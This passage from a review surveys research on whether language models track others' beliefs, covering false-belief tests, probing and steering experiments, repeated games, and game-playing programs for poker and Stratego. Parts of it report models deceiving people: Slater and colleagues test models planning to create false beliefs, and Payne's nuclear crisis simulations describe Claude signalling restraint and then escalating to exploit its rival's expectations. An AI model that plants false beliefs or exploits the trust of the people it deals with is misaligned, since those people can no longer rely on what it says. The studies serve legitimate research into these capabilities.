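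They attribute the overall improvement to the models more reliably finding an answer they could already reach, rather than to a new kind of reasoning about minds. One exchange with Claude supports this. With reasoning off, Claude answered that a man who had just filled a box with toys and labelled it "nike shoes" himself would believe that it contained shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself at once. Fourteen stories are too few to settle the matter, but the example would concern anyone using such a model for an irreversible decision, where a later correction would not help.

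Reasoning doesn't help in every test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that further training for reasoning strengthened the effect of the word "thinks". But their method scored possible completions directly, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning first, as those tested by de Haan and colleagues could.

### Training on belief questions

Reasoning training on mathematics and code may make models more reliable about beliefs, and training on belief questions may help even more. *TOM-RL* (2025) reports that it does, at least above a certain model size. Models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned to track beliefs consistently and improved on new datasets and more deeply nested beliefs. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, reasoning collapsed.

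Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, found otherwise when they trained small models on different combinations of three datasets and tested them on others. Scores rose on the kinds of task the models had practised, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks with different characteristics. Gains on unfamiliar tests appeared and disappeared unpredictably during training, and a gain on one test did not come with gains on the rest. Researchers who stopped training when a score happened to be high and checked only one new dataset could easily have reported that the skill transferred.

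Two papers by overlapping teams suggest that gains from training carry over poorly to new material. In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on first-person videos, and its score rose by about 30 percentage points on the kind of material it had practised but by at most about 6 on other material. In *ToM-Synth*, Hou, Huang and colleagues say that training on existing tests produces narrow overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of those tests instead of the skill.

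*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports the most favourable result, using four datasets it had found to be free of shortcuts. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat ordinary training on example answers by 6 per cent overall and by 10 per cent on nested beliefs, and it transferred better to unfamiliar settings. Reinforcement learning without the written reasoning did about 7 per cent worse, so the benefit came from combining the two.

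This makes it likely that training on clean material can improve the skill itself. But the trained models succeeded by tying their reasoning to cues, such as keywords and changes of state, that corresponded to real causes in these datasets. An enemy who learned which cues a military system relied on could produce them deliberately.

### From minds to actions and back

Most of these tests require the model to infer what a character believes from what she saw. The guards must instead infer what a drone's operator believes from what the drone does. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) compares the two kinds of inference, using stories with two possible answers. When a character had missed a crucial event, GPT-4 inferred her belief correctly 98 per cent of the time and predicted her action correctly 81 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 was given her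 action and had to infer her belief, it was right 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) define theory of mind as having a causal model, a set of principles about how beliefs and desires produce actions. They argue that the model needn't resemble a human one, but it should be coherent, apply across situations that differ only on the surface, and give consistent answers whether it is used to predict behaviour or to explain it. An inverse planner gives consistent answers automatically, because it uses the same formula for how people act to predict and to explain.

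In their first scenario, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents and asked which container Jason would open. They recorded the probability it gave to "box" and to "basket".

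GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a rule-based model that weighed Jason's beliefs, desires and effort as a person would. This was a fairly easy test, since the rule-based model chose the box in 85 per cent of cases. But GPT-4o agreed with that model more than with a rule that always chose the box, so it must have identified some of the cases where Jason should cross the room.

The researchers then set the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and Jason's beliefs and desires concern action and romance instead of apples and oranges. Every case in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, so a system with a general model of minds should treat them alike. The correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two versions was 0.78 for inferences about beliefs, 0.48 for predictions of actions, 0.39 for joint inferences about a belief and a desire, and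 0.18 for inferences about desires alone.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A sensible person might walk fifty steps for an orange but not wait an hour and a half for a romance. Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that the change from walking to waiting probably explains why GPT-4o matched the human-like model less well in the festival problem. They also expected correlations close to 1 but did not give people the same pair of problems, so it is unclear how consistent a person would be.

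Their consistency test avoids the problem of costs because it compares answers within a single world. Suppose GPT-4o explains Jason's walk to the basket by inferring that he likes oranges. If the researchers then state that he likes oranges and leave everything else the same, GPT-4o should predict that he walks to the basket. The researchers checked this, and also used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer about Jason's mind, given its predictions of how he would act. GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both worlds.

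That is good evidence that GPT-4o did not use one consistent model for prediction and explanation. The paper makes the stronger claim that the predictions and inferences are unrelated, but a lack of near-perfect agreement does not show that.

These findings all concern the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested that November. They expected other language models to do no better but left the question open. The results for GPT-5 and other reasoning models don't settle whether the criticism applies to later models, because de Haan and colleagues tested whether models can handle altered stories, not whether their predictions and explanations agree. Anyone with access to a newer model could run the complete set, which takes only 477 questions for each world.

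### Players instead of readers

Story-based tests ask a model about events it takes no part in. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) tested models as players in two games. In one, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a computer program, chose whether to inspect. The program took into account what the employee expected of it. Sixty-seven people and at least 49 copies of each model played 150 rounds.

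GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, statistically indistinguishable from the human average. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 14.2, DeepSeek 18.0 and GPT-4.1 18.5, all well below the human average. When these three models had to predict the employer's choice before making their own, their averages rose to 22.4, 25.1 and 27.8, respectively.

Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned much more than before. Groups that changed their choice more often also earned more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from becoming harder to predict, which requires no insight into the employer.

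Besides comparing scores, Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of learning to the players' choices. People's choices best fitted a model in which the player considers how his moves will change what the opponent does. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how deeply it reasoned according to its opponent's sophistication and did better than people. A good fit doesn't prove that a player computes what the mathematical model describes, because another process could produce the same choices.

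### Reading a belief inside a model

In every test so far, researchers had to infer what happens inside a model from its answers. They can also look inside directly, because a language model is a long series of calculations and they can record the intermediate results. Zhu and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. The researchers followed the story with the statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". Noor believes this, but it is false.

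They recorded the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, at the last word. For each head, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the activity:

P(Noor believes the statement) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers the head produced, and w is the list of weights given to those numbers. The number b shifts the weighted total, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted w and b on many stories and then tested the probe on different ones.

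Many attention heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most revealed nothing about whether the character believed it, but a group in the middle of the model revealed this with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Some heads distinguished all four combinations of whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it.

A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Similarly, a guardhouse log may record that a warning went out on the wrong channel even though the guard who decided to shoot never read the log. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change that information inside the model and see whether its answer changes.

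Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's activity in the direction that the probes associated with a character's false belief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after this change for the three kinds of question they tested.

| Question | Character saw the event: before | After | Character missed it: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does she believe, given what she saw? | 95 | 85 | 33 | 66 |
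| What will she do, given what she saw? | 92 | 88 | 30 | 41 |
| What does she believe, given what she did? | 91 | 61 | 22 | 44 |

A push in a random direction left the scores almost unchanged, so the effect depended on the specific direction rather than on disturbing the model at all. But the intervention also reduced accuracy when the character had seen everything. It may have worked partly by making the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, whether or not she was. When the model had to infer her belief from her actions, this loss outweighed the gain in the other condition, and average accuracy across the two fell from about 57 per cent to 53.

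Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a similar technique to study the effect of the word "thinks". They isolated a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to the word and found that it drove the model's answers on false-belief tests. An intervention that changes a model's answers may therefore be acting on a bias from wording rather than on a representation of what a character knows.

### How a model looks up a belief

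Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, set out to trace the whole calculation from story to answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. It processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates the information stored at every word. A typical story goes like this: Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer as follows:

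1. It marks the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. It copies the marks for the character and the object to the word for the drink. The word "coffee" now carries a label that amounts to "second character, second object", along with its own mark as the second drink.
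3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their marks to the end of the text. It uses them to look back for a drink with a matching label, and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. It looks back again, this time for the drink with that mark, and retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers claim that between these last two steps, the model holds the position of the answer rather than the answer itself. They tested this with a second story in which Carla fills her cup first, with tea, and Bob fills his bottle afterwards. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. They copied the model's internal activity at the end of the second text to the same point in the first.

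If that activity contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The model consistently answered "beer" with activity from layers 34 to 52. It answered "tea" with activity from after layer 56, because it had retrieved the word by then. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer that a simple bias could hardly produce.

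The same account covers what one character learns by watching another. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the correct answer is "unknown", and no drink has a label linking Bob to the cup. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates another mark at that sentence. When processing later words, the model uses this mark to retrieve information about Carla, and the answer changes to "coffee". The researchers are less sure of this part because they can't tell from two-character stories exactly what information the model retrieves.

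The experiments used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. A character who misses an event in these stories lacks knowledge but doesn't hold a mistaken belief, because nobody swaps the drinks afterwards. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also operates in two other models and in stories like Noor's, where the character does hold a mistaken belief.

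Within these limits, the lookback account is good evidence that some language models track beliefs, in the sense of keeping a record of who knows what and consulting it. It also fits the finding that many belief questions reduce to tracking a state, because the mechanism resembles looking up an entry in a table. The mechanism does not weigh one purpose against another. The story also supplies the entries, including who can observe whom. A model advising the guards would not be given that information about the drone, so it would first have to work out from the drone's flight whether the operator had heard their warning.

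## Whether language models track a live opponent

A drone operator who notices the guards watching the east fence may send his next drone from the west. Questions about a finished story cannot show whether a language model would keep up with him, because the story doesn't change in response to the model's answers. In a repeated game, a model has to form a view of its opponent from his moves, act on that view, and revise it when he adapts. In the employer game that Sohail and colleagues ran, making predictions helped even models that predicted no better than chance, which suggests that a model can have some of these abilities without the others.

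### Predicting a move and answering it

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They argue that most tests of language models measure only the literal kind. This limitation rarely matters when testing people, because someone who expects her opponent to play rock will play paper, but language models don't reliably act on their predictions.

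The researchers measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is how many points a player gives up by not making the best reply to this particular partner:

regret = Σ (points the best reply would earn − points the player earned)

In their simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who noticed the pattern would soon win every round and have a regret close to 0 per round, while one who chose at random would average 0 points and have a regret of 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's next move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

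| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's next move correctly almost every time but still did little better than a random player. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls this the "Knowing-Doing Gap". Choosing randomly among the three moves with equal probability guarantees an even result on average against anyone, but it wastes the chance to beat an opponent who never changes.

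Llama 2 made its predictions in response to a separate request, so it might never have made one while choosing a move. Riemer and colleagues therefore put the partner's actual next move into the prompt. Llama 3 70B, a newer model, still had a regret of 0.24 per round, nearly three times that of the simple learning program, which had to learn both the partner's habit and the value of each move.

Conversely, DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, played almost perfectly but predicted poorly, and would have done much worse if it had followed its own predictions. But its regret at rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91 per round against a partner that played tit-for-tat, responding to what the model had done.

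These results make it unsafe to infer good play from good predictions, or good predictions from good play. But functional theory of mind, as Riemer and colleagues define it, doesn't require any representation of a mind. The learning program only keeps a table of which moves have worked, and it outscored nearly every language model. The researchers accept this because they want to measure what an agent can do rather than how it does it. Testing whether a model tracks its opponent's beliefs requires knowing what those beliefs are.

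### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues solved that problem by writing the opponents as programs. In their game, a hider and a seeker each choose one of two places at the same time, 50 times in a row. The seeker gains a point if the places match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. The seeker is like a guard choosing which fence to watch, and the hider is like the drone operator.

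Some of the opponents follow simple habits, such as repeating a choice that won and changing one that lost. Others reason recursively about the model, at levels 0 to 2. For the recursive opponents, the researchers can look up two numbers before every round:

- b is the probability that the opponent gives to the model choosing the first place.
- q is the probability that the opponent itself will choose the first place.

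Suppose the opponent is the seeker and b is 0.7. The opponent expects the model to hide in the first place and will probably look there, so the model should hide in the second. The researchers scored each report of b or q by its squared distance from the true value and averaged these errors.

Most models played badly against the level-2 opponent, and larger ones weren't reliably better. In Qwen2.5, a family of open models, the version with 3 billion parameters averaged −4.9 points per match as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The version with 72 billion averaged −13.0 and −16.1. Tossing a coin would have averaged zero. Both versions did worse than that because their opponent could exploit their habits.

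Xie and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on past games, using the best reply to the opponent's actual move as the right answer. Against the level-2 opponent, it had averaged −13.5 points per match as seeker before this training and averaged 2.3 afterwards. Its average as hider improved from −14.4 to −1.2. Both new scores are close to what choosing moves by coin flip would produce, so the model may mainly have become harder to exploit.

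Another trained version, which wrote down the opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing, also improved in both roles. But on recorded matches, its reports of b had an error of 0.016, worse than the 0.011 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. The check used only six matches, and the researchers could not fully confirm that the saved model they checked was the one that had played. The result is still plausible, because this game doesn't reward accurate beliefs very much, since a model that estimates q at 0.51 makes the same choice as one that estimates it at 0.99.

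### What GPT-5.4 could and could not infer

The same researchers used GPT-5.4, a frontier model from OpenAI, to find out which step was failing. They gave it recorded matches, so that its answers couldn't affect what happened next.

GPT-5.4 calculated q to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases when it had the opponent's exact rules and starting state and updated its own record each round. In another small test, it always chose the right reply to the q it had just reported. It therefore showed no sign, at least in this game, of the gap between predicting and acting that Riemer and colleagues found in older models. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, named a best action that fitted its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker.

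GPT-5.4 had trouble working out what the opponent believed when it didn't know the rules. Across 24 ten-round matches, its reports of b had a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.013 for a constant guess of 0.5. That means GPT-5.4 was typically off by about 16 percentage points and the constant guess by about 11. The constant guess did well because the opponents' beliefs were seldom far from 0.5. GPT-5.4's reports could therefore have moved in the right direction but too far, and still had the larger error. Asking for b as well as q didn't reliably improve its forecasts of q.

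The recorded moves contained enough information to forecast q more accurately than GPT-5.4 did. A separate predictor that saw the same moves had an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. However, that predictor had trained on many matches against these kinds of opponent, and GPT-5.4 had not.

Finally, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief. It then chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3 per cent), up from 36 (66.7 per cent) when it relied on its own estimate. Beliefs taken from other matches led to much worse choices than true ones, so the content of the belief mattered. But GPT-5.4 may have needed little understanding to use the true belief, because a hider could get the same improvement from the very simple rule of going wherever the seeker doesn't expect it.

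A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had similar difficulty with unfamiliar opponents. After training to forecast q, it had an error of 0.012 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, but 0.052 when it didn't. A further round of training that left this information out of half the examples cut the error on prompts without it by about a third, compared with further training that always included it, but forecasts for level-0 opponents became worse. Guards using such a system would want to know how it performs when nobody can tell it whose drone is approaching.

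The evidence on GPT-5.4 is narrow. The test with supplied beliefs used only six recorded matches, and no other frontier model took these tests. A game with two choices often can't distinguish a player who tracks beliefs from one whose habits happen to work. The opponents were also programs whose beliefs are single numbers, which makes them much simpler than a drone operator. A harder game might make GPT-5.4 look worse, or it might reward belief tracking enough for a player who is better at it to stand out. Even so, the study is good evidence that a model can play sensibly on a belief it is given while being poor at inferring that belief from behaviour.

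### Giving someone else a belief

A commander who lights campfires on an empty hill is trying to make the enemy believe troops are there, rather than infer what the enemy already believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can plan to change someone's beliefs in this way, without saying anything to them.

The method reverses the false-belief task by giving the model a belief and asking it to plan events that produce it. In the story about the torch, the goal might be for Anna to believe the torch is in the drawer when it is in the locker. The model can move objects, change their state, and send characters in and out of rooms. A successful plan lets Anna see the torch in the drawer, sends her out, moves the torch to the locker, and keeps her away. Harder tasks involve what one character believes about another's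 belief, or require up to three goals to hold at the end.

The researchers set 120 goals in each of five settings, including a wedding reception and a military base, for a total of 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent. It was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants, although its results varied more between settings than theirs did. The comparison with people is approximate because the human participants used a drag-and-drop screen and the researchers had excluded anyone who failed two easy tasks at the start.

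Every model was more successful at creating true beliefs than false ones, as people were. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. The researchers consider this encouraging for safety. But the difference probably reflects difficulty more than honesty, since only a false belief requires hiding something from the character.

For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal had already been met and asked the models questions about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at planning how to create false beliefs than at answering questions about them. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, which suggests that the gap between answering and acting has narrowed in some newer models.

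But the characters in these tasks do nothing on their own. They go where the model sends them and watch what happens there, so the model's choices determine what each of them sees. It never has to infer what they already believe. An enemy might become suspicious if he were repeatedly sent out of the room.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes games in which both sides can act and deceive. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

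Every turn had three phases, which both players completed without seeing the other's current choice:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its rival, including how well the rival could predict it.
2. It forecast the rival's next action and gave its confidence.
3. It announced what it intended to do, in a public signal, and then privately chose what to do.

The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a value from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis, but the models saw only descriptions. Each model could also see its rival's signals and actions from the past five turns, and major betrayals stayed in its memory for longer. Sometimes a nuclear action escalated by accident, and only the side responsible was told it was an accident.

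| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions more aggressive than the signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Average error in forecasting the rival | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Payne found that Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but went further than it had announced in most of its higher-level ones. In one game, it signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward and instead threatened the rival's cities. Payne interprets this pattern as a strategy of building trust to exploit it, and notes that opponents failed to adapt although they could see Claude's record.

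The scale probably exaggerates this pattern. Large-scale military exercises score 40 and a full-scale assault scores 80, so a model that announced exercises and then launched an assault would be counted as matching its signal. Most neighbouring nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so going one step beyond a nuclear signal would usually be counted as a mismatch.

Claude's private reasoning is better evidence that some of the mismatches were deliberate. In an article for King's College London, Payne quotes Claude's explanation for a sudden nuclear escalation: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". Claude was describing its rival's belief about how it would act, and it planned to exploit that mistaken belief.

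### When the forecasts failed

The forecasting figures have the same scale problem. A model that expected exercises when the rival launched an assault would count as having predicted within 50 points. An average error of 85 points is also hard to judge without comparing it with a simple rule, such as always predicting that the rival will repeat its last action. Payne's results table gives no such comparison. Such a comparison mattered in the hide-and-seek study, where GPT-5.4's belief reports might have looked respectable if nobody had compared them with a constant guess.

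The worst failures came when a rival changed its behaviour. In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game it played against another model. In the twelve games with a deadline, it won six of the eight it played, often by escalating suddenly near the end. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one of these games, Claude was comfortably ahead with one turn left before the deadline. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would at most set off a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

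Gemini made a similar mistake in a game that lasted 19 turns. It predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini also underestimated the danger in another game, where it wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike but still forecast only a threat.

These opponents had a reasonable model of how GPT-5.2 usually behaved, but a poor one of what it would do when waiting meant certain defeat. A person who understood its aims might have seen that the deadline changed its incentives. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He cautions that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding.

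GPT-5.2 could also misread its rivals. Claude habitually went further than it had signalled, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control without considering that it might be deliberate. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 seems to have assumed that Claude valued consistency as much as GPT-5.2 did. Cuzzolin's advice to begin by simulating an unfamiliar agent with one's own reasoning carries the same risk.

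### Why no model gave ground

The models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the rival, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. A losing model sometimes became less violent, but the mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which the models chose 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time.

Payne suggests that training may have made surrender harder for the models to learn than escalation, or that they considered any concession ruinous to their reputation. The design of the game offers a simpler explanation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Several scenarios also warned the players against backing down. In one, three allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader appeared weak. A player who understood these instructions perfectly might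 never concede either. The finding would be stronger evidence about the models if they still never conceded in a game that sometimes rewarded concession.

### How far this revises Payne's argument

By 2024, Payne had already dropped his claim that AI makes no attempt to understand other minds. His simulation supports this change of view, because the models in it described their rivals' beliefs, predicted their actions, and used those descriptions to justify deceiving them.

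He also calls these assessments "unprompted", but his procedure required every model to assess its rival on every turn, so the games don't show whether a model would have done so without being asked. An officer who consulted a model about a crisis without asking for such an assessment might get a plan that doesn't account for how the enemy sees the crisis.

Payne also claimed in 2021 that AI is less able to gauge intentions outside closed worlds. The simulation does little to test this, because two players with 30 options and a territory score are a closed world too. Even there, the forecasts failed when the rival's incentives changed. Payne now summarises his 2021 book as arguing that machines lack the bodies and emotions that shape human judgement about war, and he still takes that idea seriously. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and he suggests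 the models may have done so readily because they don't feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Payne argues that the models' written reasoning at least influenced their choices, whether or not it reflected accurate modelling. Each phase received the text of the earlier ones, and Claude, the best forecaster, also won the most games. But three models are too few to establish a link between forecasting and winning, and Claude won only two of its six games with a deadline. Reasoning can also influence a choice and be wrong. Xie and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B whose stated forecast, best reply and final choice agreed with one another over 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts were worse than a constant guess and it lost points on average.

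Payne's full published results would allow a more direct check. When Claude wrote that its rival expected restraint, for example, the rival had recorded a forecast of Claude's next action on the same turn. Comparing the two across all 329 turns would show how often the models were right about each other's expectations. A researcher could also replace a model's assessment of its rival with one from a different game before the model makes its forecast. If the forecasts got no worse, the original assessments had contributed little to them.

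## Games that can be won without modelling the opponent

Several of the language models that played hide-and-seek against Xie and colleagues' programs scored lower than they would have by tossing a coin, which requires no model of the opponent. In some games, a player who forecasts badly does better not to forecast at all. The programs that beat the best human players of poker and Stratego use the same idea with far more computing.

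### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then show it. If the coins match, one player, the matcher, wins a point from the other. If they differ, he loses a point. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and his opponent does so with probability q, the matcher's average score per round is:

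average = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

When p is 0.5, the first bracket is zero, so the average is zero whatever q is. The matcher doesn't need to know his opponent's habits, or whether the opponent has been studying his. But he must choose at random, because an opponent could predict a player who alternated.

If p is anything other than one half, an opponent who knows p can make the matcher lose on average. Showing heads half the time is therefore the matcher's minimax strategy, the one with the best worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that both players have a minimax strategy in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices. If both use theirs, neither can gain by being the only one to switch, so game theorists also call these equilibrium strategies.

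If the opponent shows heads 70 per cent of the time, a matcher who notices can win more often by favouring heads, but the opponent may notice this and switch to tails.

| How often the matcher shows heads | Average against 70% heads | Average if the opponent switches to tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.08 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 0.24 | −0.6 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −1 |

Using an opponent model, which represents how a particular opponent chooses, thus lets a player win more but also exposes him to losses. A matcher who always shows heads is about 20 points ahead after 50 rounds. If the opponent then switches to tails and the matcher takes more than 20 rounds to notice, he loses the whole lead. The opponent might have faked the habit, since he loses 0.4 points a round while keeping it up and gains a full point a round once he switches.

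Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe the same danger in rock-paper-scissors. They add that known methods for exploiting an opponent need too many observations to compete with people, except in small games.

Playing heads at random half the time only breaks even on average in matching pennies, because neither heads nor tails is a mistake against it. In poker, however, a player who folds the best possible hand loses money against any opponent, so a program that plays close to equilibrium profits from such mistakes without having to detect them.

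### Learning poker by self-play

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for anyone to work out an equilibrium by hand. Programs approximate one through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Brown and Sandholm explain the usual method, counterfactual regret minimisation:

1. The program plays a hand against its copies, choosing at random to begin with.
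2. For each decision, it calculates how much better or worse every other action would have done against the same strategies.
3. It adds each difference to a running total for that action, which researchers call its regret.
4. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

When a program learns a two-player zero-sum game by minimising regret against a copy of itself, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, a matcher who began to favour heads would start losing to a copy that showed tails. The matcher's regret for not showing tails would then grow, leading him to show tails more often.

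Poker researchers measure results per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) reported that their program, DeepStack, beat 33 professionals by an average of 492 over 44,852 hands. Only 11 of the players finished the 3,000 hands requested. Against those 11, the program's estimated margin was 394, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

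In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four specialists in this form of poker by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that the match lasted 120,000 hands. Two years earlier, a program had lost a similar match by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Libratus sometimes bet far more than people normally do, but it didn't choose those bets by exploiting patterns in human expectations. According to Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, the developers of every superhuman program for two-player zero-sum games up to that time had tried to approximate an equilibrium rather than find an opponent's weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes from Libratus's play that a strong enough system will exploit patterns in human expectations. That may describe how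 the bets affected people.

Libratus did change during the match. Scharre (2023) recounts in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that the professionals found situations it had not worked out properly, and that the researchers ran extra calculations for those situations overnight. The professionals' play therefore influenced which gaps the researchers filled, but the calculations improved Libratus's poker strategy without modelling the four players.

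### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece reveals its rank only when it fights. There are 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em but more than 10^33 ways to arrange the Stratego pieces, so programs can't calculate a value for every possible arrangement as they do for every hand in poker.

Simple self-play also tends to go round in circles. In matching pennies, if one copy favours heads, the other learns to exploit that, the first learns to exploit the response, and neither settles. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dampened these cycles in a program called DeepNash, using three steps:

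1. They changed the rewards so that a player loses points for straying from a reference strategy.
2. The program learned until its strategy for this altered game stopped changing.
3. That strategy became the new reference, and the process started again.

Matching pennies illustrates the method. Both players start from a reference strategy of showing heads 99.9 per cent of the time. After one pass, one player shows heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 26 per cent. Further passes bring both towards 50 per cent.

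DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website in April 2022, which put it third in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight older programs. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), who built a competing program, point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by then. Those who remained didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

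Sokota and colleagues gave their program, Ataraxos, a harder test. Over three weeks it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. The researchers had told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely keep exploiting any weakness he found. This makes the match better evidence for the worst-case guarantee than most matches, though 20 games against one player can't rule out a weakness he missed.

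The approach also works in a faster game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

The table compares the computing each program needed for training. A core hour is one processor core running for an hour.

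| Program | Game | Computing | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player poker | About 15 million core hours | – |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | 12,400 core hours | $144 |
| DeepNash (2022) | Stratego | 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips for two to three months | $3 million to $4.5 million |
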